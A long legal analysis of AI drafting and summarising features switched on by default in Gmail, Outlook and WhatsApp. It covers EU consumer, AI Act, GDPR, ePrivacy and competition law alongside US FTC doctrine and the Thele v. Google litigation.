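The main criticism of the proposal is that it gives people an off switch when it could have required features to start off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes that the European Commission considered disabling attention-maximising features by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because it was worried about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. In its public consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. (That is a majority of people who already favoured regulation, so it says little about consumers in general.)

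Members of the European Parliament have made similar objections. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, quotes Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, as saying that shifting the responsibility onto users isn't enough. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, predicted another "stupid cookie banner". Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks that encourage them to exercise or learn a language, and that the off switch would have to be very visible.

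Virkkunen's reply is somewhat persuasive for a language app that people chose because of its streaks, but less so for a drafting tool added to an email account years after the user opened the account. Even so, the critics' proposal would change little for drafting tools, because the dispute is about Article 17, which probably doesn't cover them.

Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether companies could use an off switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation. This matters more for built-in features. Google could argue that it didn't manipulate users because they were free to turn the feature off. Parliament could prevent that defence by stating that an off switch doesn't make an otherwise manipulative design lawful.

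Other critics think the proposal adds too much or is badly drafted. Months before the proposal was published, PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarised an argument that existing EU laws already partly cover many of these practices. They do, but a regulator needs far more evidence to prove each part of the general test than to show that a practice is on a blacklist. Sibony and colleagues welcome the European Commission's power to update the list of dark patterns without new legislation, and would extend that power to the whole blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether such an important power can be delegated. The day before the proposal appeared, the European consumer organisation BEUC supported it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*.

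### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. It has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It protects any person, not just consumers, so it can cover employees. It also counts harm to "another person", which could include someone the user corresponds with. But the ban applies only when all of its elements are met, and they are hard to meet.

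The system must use techniques that are subliminal, meaning people cannot consciously perceive them, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Grey text on a screen is visible, so it isn't subliminal even if people underestimate its influence. The biased tool in the Cornell experiments might count as purposefully manipulative, since the researchers instructed it to favour one side and did not tell most participants. An ordinary model that happens to favour one side probably would not, but a company that measured the bias and kept it because it was profitable would have a weaker defence.

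The technique must aim to materially distort behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. An answer in an opinion survey is at most weak evidence of behaviour. However, warnings did not reduce the shift in opinion, which suggests that people could not easily correct for the influence. That would help a regulator show material distortion.

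The distortion must cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Someone whose view of standardised testing shifts by half a point may never make any decision about it. The regulator would need evidence of a changed decision, such as a vote, purchase or job application.

That decision must cause **significant harm** to somebody, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial and, according to the Act's preamble, can build up over time. The company need not have intended it. But a slight change of opinion isn't a harm in the ordinary sense, and the new opinion may be better.

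A small shift in opinion therefore fails on the last two elements and very likely on distortion as well. The Act requires the harm to follow from decisions that the system changed, so a regulator who argued that tiny shifts add up to something significant across all of Gmail's users would still have to identify those decisions.

The ban could apply to a more extreme product. Suppose a company secretly tuned its drafting tool to coax people who wrote about debt into taking its partner's high-interest loans, and many of them lost their savings. One could then argue that all four elements of the ban were met. The preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation, but a secret inducement would hardly qualify as such a practice.

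### A default-on suggestion under American law

Suppose an email company switches on a free drafting tool for everyone and puts the off switch several menus deep. Under its unfairness test, the FTC would consider whether the tool causes substantial injury, whether users can reasonably avoid that injury, and whether the tool's benefits outweigh it.

Proving substantial injury is the biggest obstacle to an unfairness claim. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, such injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough. A slightly altered opinion or an unwanted suggestion would probably not count, but a small harm to many people can be substantial. If 10 million people each spent ten minutes finding the switch, and their time was worth $20 an hour, the lost time would be worth about $33 million. A court might accept lost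 time as an injury, but the FTC would have to show that this many people had searched for the switch.

Consumers can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and a practical way to prevent it, so a clear notice and a working switch would normally defeat the FTC's case. This weakens the argument about lost time, because people who can find a switch in ten minutes can also use it. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a setting that resets, because the user has already done what the law expects and the company has undone it. The aunt can't avoid the processing of her messages, but the FTC would still have to identify a substantial injury to her.

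The benefits include saved time and help for people who find writing difficult. The FTC should compare the default-on tool with the same tool offered through a simple question or with an obvious off switch, because almost all the benefits would remain. A company would compare it with having no tool at all. Under the FTC's comparison, hiding the off switch has practically no benefit. Turning the tool on by default has some, because people who would like it may never discover it otherwise.

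The FTC's 2022 settlement with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, shows what the agency can do about defaults when the injury is clearer. The charges included an unfair-practice claim that Epic left live voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers. The government alleged that strangers had bullied, threatened and harassed some of them, and that the switch Epic eventually added was hard to find. The order required Epic to turn chat off by default for young players. A drafting tool doesn't put users in contact with strangers, so the FTC would find it much harder to prove comparable harm.

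In 2017 the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle with the FTC and New Jersey over software that recorded what people watched. The software was on by default, and Vizio had added it to some older sets through an update. The FTC called the tracking unfair, but its acting chair, Maureen Ohlhausen, questioned whether it caused the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires. A settlement is not a court ruling, and the doubt about substantial injury would be stronger for a feature that only suggests text.

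State attorneys general may find it easier than the FTC to prove unfairness, because some states still apply an older, broader test that considers whether a practice offends public policy or is unethical. A company that satisfies the FTC could still violate state law.

### Quiet changes to terms, and the December 2025 order

In February 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies in a blog post that it could be unfair or deceptive to adopt looser data practices, such as using customers' data to train AI, and tell customers only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to the terms of service or privacy policy. The post created no new rule, but the FTC had already brought such cases. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one.

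The reasoning in the FTC's 2024 warning applies to built-in features when the company breaks an earlier promise. If an email provider had said it would not use message content for AI and then switched on a tool that did, adding a paragraph to its terms would not be enough. The warning would add little if the provider had made no such promise and kept the data within the uses it had described. The FTC would then have to prove that the default itself was unfair, which would involve the difficulties of showing injury.

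President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 could affect state rules more than the FTC's own cases do. It directed the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement within 90 days on how section 5 applies to AI models, including when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers when it makes the company alter accurate answers. Anyone advising on a state bill will need to know what the FTC has since issued.

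A policy statement of this kind has limited force because it gives only the agency's view of the law, and a court would decide for itself whether section 5 overrides a state statute. The theory also fits built-in features badly. A state law requiring a drafting tool to be off by default, or to stay off once the user had disabled it, would not change any output. A law requiring balanced suggestions would, but the sentences that software proposes for users to say are often opinions or courtesies, which are hard to call truthful outputs of the company's model.

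## Establishing permission to read messages, at home and at work

A reply tool that is on by default reads other people's messages as well as the user's own, and those people cannot turn it off. Consumer law does little for them because they are not buying anything. Privacy law and the older law on the secrecy of communications protect everyone in a conversation, including people who write from work, so a company needs to know whose permission it has.

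### What the software needs to read

Suppose the aunt writes, "The second one, then, if that's easier." A language model that received only this line could not summarise or answer it, because the options are in earlier messages. The program therefore gives the model the thread, including everything the aunt and anyone copied in have written. Text completion needs only the draft to finish a phrase like "Looking forward to hearing from", though the thread would help with names and dates. A company that sends the whole thread for every feature will struggle to show that each feature needs it.

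The processing can happen on the user's device, in which case the text never leaves it. Gmail and Outlook mostly use their providers' cloud servers. Those servers already hold the messages in a form that software can read, so summarizing a message is a new use of the text but doesn't send it anywhere else.

WhatsApp can't work like that because it encrypts messages so that only the phones in a chat can read them. Under Meta's published design, the phone checks cryptographic proof of which program a remote machine is running, then encrypts the messages so that only that machine can open them. The machine writes the summary in memory sealed off from the rest of Meta's systems, sends it back encrypted and keeps no copy. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Meta, which makes it hard for anyone there to single out one person's requests.

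Processing messages on the device raises the fewest legal problems, since no outsider receives them. Meta's sealed environment is harder to classify. If it works, nobody at Meta can see the text, but EU data protection law probably still applies because Meta designed the system and its machines process the messages. The seal helps Meta argue that the processing is proportionate, but it doesn't mean that anyone has given permission for it.

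### Thele v. Google

The most direct American test so far is *Thele v. Google*, which began in a California federal court in November 2025. Thomas Thele and another Gmail user claim that Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet used to be off unless users turned it on, and that in October 2025 Google turned it on for everyone without telling them. Google denies any wrongdoing. The proposed class, as the National Law Review quotes it, is limited to US residents with Google accounts, so it would exclude people who write to Gmail users but have no Google account themselves.

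The strongest claim is probably under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law that requires the consent of everyone in a communication and allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. The federal Wiretap Act generally requires only one party's consent, so under that law a user's agreement would cover the aunt's messages too. The claim under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to stored messages, looks weaker because the Act exempts access that the email provider authorises. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) lists three further claims, under California's computer-access law, the state's constitutional right to privacy and the tort of intrusion upon seclusion, which means prying into private affairs in a highly offensive way.

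In January 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not alleged any access to their data or any harm (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*). Judge Noel Wise dismissed it on 7 July because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury. Wen, a litigator whose firm defends companies in such cases, explains that the complaint listed financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" gleaned, but did not identify any data that Gemini had accessed or used. The plaintiffs also had no standing to seek an injunction, because they could remove any future risk by disabling the feature.

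The ruling therefore leaves open whether Google may read email by default. It also indicates that a better complaint would include signs that Gemini had used someone's data. Wise gave personalised suggestions and targeted advertisements as examples, in a passage quoted in Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Gmail's newer reply tool could produce this kind of evidence. If it proposes an answer mentioning a hospital appointment from three messages earlier, a screenshot shows that the software processed that message. A user who sees no suggestion has no such evidence, since only Google knows what its software read. The reasoning about injunctions also doesn't fit users' correspondents, who can't turn the features off.

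Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their claims. On 18 August MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported an amended complaint, which accuses Google of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in. There was no known ruling on it by early December.

### How other American courts have treated AI that listens

Plaintiffs have got further when they could identify a conversation that the software had processed. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, which Farley and Saladrigas also discuss, a caller alleged that the phone company RingCentral had used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics without callers' knowledge. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois accepted this as an injury, because secret listening resembles the tort of intrusion upon seclusion.

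She lost anyway, because the federal Wiretap Act exempts a communications provider that acts in the ordinary course of its business, and the court found AI analysis essential to a service that RingCentral sold as an "AI-powered business communications platform". Google could make the same argument about Gmail, now that it advertises Gmail's "Gemini era", although Gmail delivered email for some twenty years without Gemini. In 2013 a California federal judge read the exemption narrowly in a case about Google's scanning of emails to target advertising, and refused to assume that people with other email accounts had consented just by emailing a Gmail address. The case later failed because the judge found that consent varied too much from person to person for a class action.

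Farley and Saladrigas expect the exemption to push plaintiffs towards state laws like California's. In November 2025 another federal court in California let a claim proceed against Invoca, which analyses customer calls for businesses. The court asked whether Invoca was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, though other judges require actual use. This "mere capability" test is consistent with *Thele* because it determines whether a software company counts as an outsider to a conversation it has processed, and the *Thele* plaintiffs had not shown that Gemini processed their conversations at all.

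Google would have two good arguments against a claim by the aunt under California law. The main wiretapping provision covers messages in transit, and Gemini might not read hers until after delivery. Google is also her relative's email provider, which makes it look less like an eavesdropper.

Advertising could weaken the second reply. The *Lisota* court distinguished cases in which a provider had used messages to target advertisements, a purpose separate from carrying the messages. Google stopped scanning inboxes for that purpose in 2017. But under a privacy policy that took effect on 16 October 2026, Google may use Gmail data to inform advertisements if the user connects Gmail to services such as Google's AI search, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). Google excludes sensitive categories such as health and gives advertisers no access to the inbox.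 The user chooses whether to connect Gmail, but the inbox also contains messages from people who did not make that choice, such as the aunt.

### Google's account of its settings

Google introduced the "smart features" setting in November 2020. At the time, it covered sorting mail into tabs, Smart Compose, cards for parcels and travel bookings, and calendar entries made from emails, according to 9to5Google's *New Gmail setting controls whether emails are used to ‘personalize’ your Google* (2020). A second setting controlled the use of the same data in other products, and Google has since split it in two. Google tells administrators that one of these, "smart features in Google Workspace", now controls whether Gemini can summarise content and create drafts.

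When reports of a secret change to Gmail spread in November 2025, Gmail's official account replied that Google had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* reproduces the statement. Malwarebytes, a security company that had helped spread the story, corrected it the next day. Its *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025) now says the settings weren't new, but that users' experience of the default seemed to vary.

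Google and its critics could both be right. Suppose someone's setting was on in 2020 so that Gmail could track parcels, and Google later put Gemini under that setting or its successor. Google would then have changed what the setting allowed without changing the setting itself. Brinkmann (2025) says in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default* that the smart features came to include Gemini during 2025. It is for the court to establish whether anything like this happened to Thele.

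The promise about training is also narrower than it sounds, because Google may use people's content to improve smart features while those features are on. Turning them off stops further use, but what Google has already learned from the content may persist.

According to Google's help pages, smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK, Switzerland and Japan. For organisations' accounts, Google states that they are on by default everywhere else, including the United States. The tools that Google switched on for Workspace accounts in November 2026 depend on smart features, so a firm in Dublin that has never changed the setting should not have received them, while a firm in Dallas should. Brinkmann found the features on in one account of his own despite the European default, but this is a single case, and he may have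 accepted an earlier prompt.

Google doesn't explain its choice of regions, but the likely reason is the law. All four regions restrict what a communications company may do with the content of messages, and in the EU consent requires a clear affirmative act. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box doesn't count.

### The legal basis under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one of six legal bases for processing anybody's personal data. For users in Europe, Google relies on consent to provide smart features and on its "legitimate interests" to improve them. The second basis requires a genuine interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a fair balance with the rights of the people concerned.

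The user can't consent on the aunt's behalf. Google lists no separate legal basis for correspondents on that help page, but would presumably have to rely on legitimate interests for them. If the user asks for a summary of a long thread, Google has a good case, since it can't summarize the thread without the aunt's messages and she expected the user to read them. The case is weaker if the software processes every incoming thread on the chance that somebody wants a suggestion. The user needs no legal basis, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the tool.

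Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, political opinions and other sensitive subjects, and a company can't process it on the basis of legitimate interests alone. An email about the aunt's operation would normally require her explicit consent. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a company which collects mixed data in bulk breaks these rules if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Google could cite *GC and Others* (2019) in response, where the Court accepted that a search engine can't check every page beforehand and must apply the rules within its powers and capabilities. It could also argue that, on the strictest reading, ordinary spam filters would be illegal. No company can be confident how a court would rule, and a company in breach can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

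The aunt also has a right to know about the processing and to object to it. A company that didn't collect the data from her directly may publish a general notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, but she is unlikely to read the privacy notice of an email service she doesn't use.

### The secrecy of communications

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 is older and stricter. Article 5(1) requires member states to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" by anyone other than the users, without the consent of "the users concerned". The main exceptions are for legal authorisation and for storage needed to deliver the message. Since December 2020 the rule has covered services like Gmail and WhatsApp. (In 2019 the Court of Justice had held that Gmail fell outside the earlier definition.)

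Legitimate interests are no defence under Article 5(1), so Google's reliance on them to improve its features is doubtful, at least where it uses the text of emails to do so. EU legislators seem to have thought that Article 5(1) covers automated scanning even if no human reads the result. In 2021 they passed a temporary exception to it so that email and messaging companies could go on scanning for child sexual abuse material, which would have been unnecessary if the rule didn't cover automated scanning.

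A better argument is that the protection ends when the message arrives. People are generally free to show their letters to anyone, and the Directive's preamble says that the transmission of an email is complete once the addressee collects it from the server. But that passage concerns when companies must delete traffic data, not reading content. Most Gmail messages also stay on the server for years, and Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2009 that the secrecy of telecommunications still protects emails left on a provider's server, even after the recipient has read them.

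The plural "users" suggests that both the aunt and her relative must agree. Commenting in 2017 on a planned replacement for the Directive, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that services one person requests, such as search, translation and virtual assistants, should need only that person's consent. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the replacement, so this exception never became law. Regulators are still unlikely to pursue a company over a summary that a user requested, because requiring both people's consent would also outlaw searching one's own inbox without it. A tool that is on by default runs a far greater risk of enforcement, since neither person has agreed to it.

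The Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would confirm that a company can rely on legitimate interests under the GDPR to develop and operate AI, except where another law requires consent. People would have an unconditional right to object. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive does require consent, and the proposal would leave it in place, so a company could have a clearer basis under the GDPR and still lack permission to read the messages. Parliament and the Council may have amended the proposal, so the current text is worth checking before relying on it.

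Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 addresses the point more directly. Consent makes an interception lawful only if both sender and recipient give it, but a provider may also intercept messages for purposes connected with providing its service. Whether an unrequested summary is part of providing email would be disputed, much as in *Lisota*.

### Employees and their employers

An employee who uses Outlook at work generally isn't a consumer under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The employer chose the software and agreed to the terms. Employees' protection therefore comes mostly from the employer's legal duties.

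Under the GDPR, the employer is normally the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and Microsoft or Google is its processor, which must follow its instructions. The employer can seldom rely on employees' consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so it will usually rely on legitimate interests instead. It must tell employees what the software does with their messages and, if the processing is likely to create a high risk, assess that risk beforehand.

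Default-on updates fit badly with these duties. Microsoft told administrators they did not need to change anything before Copilot appeared in Outlook's compose window, but an employer that does nothing still allows a new kind of processing to begin. It is safer to block the feature until somebody has assessed it.

In Germany, the elected works council may have to agree first. It has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the Federal Labour Court applied this right to Microsoft's office suite in 2022. A Hamburg court found no such right in 2024 when staff used ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see their use. An AI feature in the employer's own email system is closer to the 2022 case if it records who uses it. In France, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools in February 2025 because the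 company had begun piloting them before it finished consulting its staff committee. An employer runs a similar risk if it lets a feature be switched on by default without consulting staff representatives.

The AI Act adds little for ordinary drafting and summaries. The employer is a deployer under the Act, but it must arrange human oversight and inform workers in advance only if the system is high-risk, as software that evaluates employees' performance is. A tool that summarises threads isn't high-risk in itself, but it could become so if a manager used it to rank staff by their emails. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

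American employees have fewer protections. The Stored Communications Act's exemption for providers usually covers an employer that runs its own email system. New York requires employers to give written notice if they monitor electronic communications, but it isn't clear that using a tool to draft replies counts as monitoring.

Administrator controls can also be weaker than they look. Google lets an administrator choose whether smart features start on or off, but users can override the choice. This respects employees' preferences, but a law firm can't keep client emails away from Gemini with this setting alone. It would have to disable the Gemini features.

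### A precaution and a failure

In February 2026 the European Parliament's IT department disabled built-in AI features, including writing assistants, on the work devices of members and employees, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). The objection in an internal email was that some features sent data to the cloud for tasks the device could have handled. Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026) reported that the department was still working out how much data the AI companies received. Nobody reported a leak, but the decision is evidence that a well-resourced institution couldn't establish where its messages were going, and a small firm is unlikely to do better.

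An organisation can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule meant to stop software such as Copilot from processing labelled items. An error in Microsoft's code caused Copilot Chat to summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these policies. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers raised the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. Microsoft acknowledged the fault in a notice to administrators, quoted in Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (2026), and began to roll out a fix in February.

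Other folders seem to have been unaffected. But as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out, a sent reply usually has the earlier messages beneath it, so Copilot was presumably reading correspondents' emails too.

The fault was less serious than a leak to strangers, because Copilot was drawing on the user's own folders, which the user could already open. But the organisation had forbidden the processing, perhaps because it had promised a client that no AI would process the file. In the EU, an employer in this position must decide whether it has suffered a personal data breach, which includes unauthorised access to personal data as well as loss. If so, it must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. The processor must tell the employer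 about a breach without undue delay, and the employer can hardly start its assessment until then.

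## Using competition law when a dominant product carries the feature

An employer who doesn't trust the assistant inside an email program might prefer a rival's assistant, or none. The company that makes the program controls both options, because it decides what the program includes and which outside tools can work in it. Competition law limits that power, mainly through the rule against tying, which means supplying one product only together with another. Most companies may tie their products freely, but in the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from doing so if the tie harms competition and the company can't justify it.

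### How a regulator proves tying

The EU's General Court set out the test in *Microsoft* (2007), a case about Windows and its built-in media player.

The regulator first has to show that there are two products, which depends on whether customers would want one without the other or would buy them from different suppliers. A chatbot meets this test easily, because ChatGPT and Claude exist as separate products. Text completion is a harder case. Grammarly has long sold writing help that works inside other companies' programs, but a court could decide that completion has become an ordinary part of email, as spellchecking has.

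Next, the company must be dominant in the first product, though it doesn't have to be dominant in AI. Dominance means that the company can act largely independently of competitors and customers, and courts usually presume it from a market share of 50% or more.

Customers must also have no real choice but to take the second product with the first. Microsoft's media player was free, and customers could ignore it or install another, but the court still found this element met because they could not get Windows without it. Letting users turn off an AI feature is therefore not a complete defence.

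Finally, the tie must be capable of harming competition by shutting rivals out. In *Google Android* (2022), the General Court accepted that people tend to stay with a pre-installed app even when they can download a rival's. The company can still defend the tie by proving that benefits such as better security outweigh the harm.

American law has similar elements but is more lenient towards software. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court refused to treat bundling a browser with Windows as automatically illegal, because a strict rule might discourage useful additions. A plaintiff challenging a similar bundle would have to show that its harm to competition outweighs its benefits.

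Here is how the European test might apply to three products.

| Element | Meta AI in WhatsApp | Copilot in business Outlook | Suggested replies in Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two products | Very likely | Yes, Microsoft sells a Copilot licence separately | Arguable |
| Dominance in the first | Yes, according to the Italian authority | Plausible | Doubtful |
| No real choice | Likely | No for the paid licence; arguable for the free Copilot Chat | Arguable, despite the off switch |
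| Harm to rivals | Disputed | Disputed | Hard to show |

Competition law can protect people's choice of assistant, but it sets no standard for what the assistant writes. If WhatsApp offered five chatbots that all favoured fracking, users could choose between suppliers but would get the same slant from each. Competition could even make distortion worse, because fewer writers in Röttger and colleagues' study preferred the AI's paragraphs when those paragraphs distorted less.

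Suggestions that promote the company's own services are a partial exception. In *Google Shopping* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a dominant company can break the law by favouring its own service in a discriminatory way. A suggested reply in Gmail that always proposed Google Meet might be unlawful on this basis, but only if Google were dominant in email.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

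In March 2025 Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp without users requesting it. The Italian Competition Authority opened case A576 on this in July and inspected the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary. The Authority suspects tying, in which Meta may be using WhatsApp to bring customers to Meta AI without having to win them on merit. It is also concerned about lock-in, because Meta AI's answers appear to become more useful as it learns about the user, which makes leaving harder.

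Meta has replied that it gives people free access to AI in an app they already know and that they can choose whether to use it. Under the 2007 ruling, being able to ignore Meta AI doesn't count as a choice to take WhatsApp without it. But it helps Meta on the last element, harm to competition, because rivals may lose little if users ignore the button. ChatGPT, for example, had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, almost a year after Meta AI appeared in WhatsApp. The Authority can answer that smaller rivals are more vulnerable and that it only has to show that harm is likely. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* calls the integration "a fairly clear cut abuse of dominance case", which seems too confident about the harm.

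Meta then gave the Authority a stronger case on 15 October 2025, when it introduced new terms for WhatsApp Business Solution, the service companies use to message their customers. The terms barred providers of general-purpose chatbots, with full effect from 15 January 2026. OpenAI had used the service to offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp. The Authority extended its investigation to the terms on 25 November. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them immediately, because they might do serious and irreparable harm before the investigation ended (Italian Competition Authority, *Meta AI*, 2025).

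The legal theory here is refusal to deal. A dominant company normally has to share its facilities only if rivals can't do without them. In *Android Auto* (2025), however, the Court of Justice held that this condition doesn't apply to a platform that the company developed for others to use. Wolters Kluwer argues that WhatsApp Business Solution is such a platform. Meta can object that it built the service for businesses such as shops and airlines to talk to customers, but it had allowed chatbots on the service before excluding them.

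The Authority had also considered stopping Meta from making Meta AI more prominent during the investigation, according to Wolters Kluwer. The order it announced in December dealt with the terms and left Meta AI in the search bar. When it opened the case, the Authority set a deadline of 31 December 2026.

### The European Commission's order and Brazil

The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 for the rest of the European Economic Area. It concerns the terms that excluded rivals, so the Italian case remains the main test of whether pre-installing an assistant counts as tying. In February 2026 the Commission notified Meta of a potential abuse, as Jornal Económico's *Comissão Europeia obriga Meta a reabrir WhatsApp a assistentes de IA* (2026) reports. Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee.

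In *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Chan (2026) quotes the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, calling the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". Press reports in March put it at roughly 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country. A company whose chatbot sent someone ten answers a day would owe Meta between €15 and €40 a month for that user. Few free services could afford that, and it would use up most or all of a typical €20 subscription.

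On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days. It was the first interim order of this kind since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

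Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free while European businesses pay for it. This is a fair complaint about who pays for the servers. But MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes the order as restoring the earlier conditions, which included free service messages (replies to someone who wrote first). Ordinary businesses could already send these for free.

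According to MLex, the Commission rejected three other arguments: that chatbots don't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The first is Meta's strongest, because people can reach ChatGPT through its own app or a browser. It might defeat a claim that WhatsApp is indispensable, but after *Android Auto* the Commission may not have to prove it is indispensable.

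Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the same terms in January 2026. A court blocked the order for a time, but CADE's tribunal upheld it in March, and Meta offered rivals paid access there too. Magalhães (2026), in *PL das big techs*, reports that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has approved Bill 4675/2025, which would let CADE regulate and supervise large technology companies (Folha de S.Paulo, *Governo Lula e relator querem aprovar regulação concorrencial das big techs*, 2026). The bill still needs the Senate's approval. Folha de S.Paulo warned in October that a more right-wing Congress could block it next year, and that the United States was resisting it.

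None of these orders opens WhatsApp's built-in features to rivals. A chatbot that uses WhatsApp Business Solution is a contact in the user's list. It can answer messages the user sends it, but only Meta's own AI can summarise the user's chats with other people or suggest replies to them inside WhatsApp.

### Whether the Digital Markets Act covers built-in assistants

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. The Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse first, but each duty covers only certain services, and many built-in AI features aren't covered.

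In its first designations under the Digital Markets Act in 2023, the Commission accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com were not important gateways between businesses and consumers, even though both were big enough to qualify. It did designate WhatsApp, but the Act's duty to open messaging services requires WhatsApp to work with other messaging services, not with chatbots. Virtual assistants are on the Act's list of services, so the Commission could designate a chatbot in its own right, but none of the 22 services it designated in 2023 was a chatbot.

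The DMA has most effect on AI in operating systems. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows and must let users uninstall apps easily. This helps users remove a separate Copilot app, but not the Copilot features in Outlook's compose window. In autumn 2025 Microsoft began automatically installing its Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that had its office programs, except in the European Economic Area. The DMA is a likely reason for the exception.

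The Commission applied the DMA to assistants more directly in January 2026, when it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The DMA gives the Commission six months to finish such proceedings. The resulting decision is the place to start for anyone advising a company that wants to put an assistant on Android.

Access duties can also delay features. In June 2024 Apple cited the DMA's interoperability rules when it held back Apple Intelligence in the EU, and iPhone users there waited until spring 2025. Officials can't easily tell how much of such a delay was needed to comply with the law and how much was a bargaining tactic.

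### The British proposal on Microsoft

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. A company can receive this status if it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company. Imposing one requires considerably less proof than a tying case. The CMA doesn't need evidence of past or present harm, so it could act on Copilot before rivals have lost much business.

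The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), which invited comments in May, includes Copilot's features in Outlook, Word and Excel. It raises three concerns relevant to these features. Microsoft might add AI tools to existing bundles in a way that leaves rivals unable to compete. It might keep better technical connections and data for its own products. Its defaults, prompts and button placement might also steer staff towards Copilot. The CMA adds that features which learn from use become more valuable over time. This resembles the Italian concern about lock-in.

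In October the CMA provisionally concluded that Microsoft's position and commercial practices could restrict competition by making it hard for customers to switch and for rival products to integrate. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) lists the areas where the CMA might intervene, including bundling, developers' ability to connect competing services, and customers' ability to choose other AI tools alongside or instead of Copilot. Any remedy would need its own consultation and legal justification.

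In June, Microsoft (2026) said that Copilot is an optional paid add-on which administrators control, and that companies such as Google and Anthropic can connect their AI to Microsoft's programs through the same interfaces Microsoft uses. It also argued that entrenched market power is implausible when ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users and Gemini has about 900 million monthly users. After the October proposal, it repeated that Copilot works with competing services.

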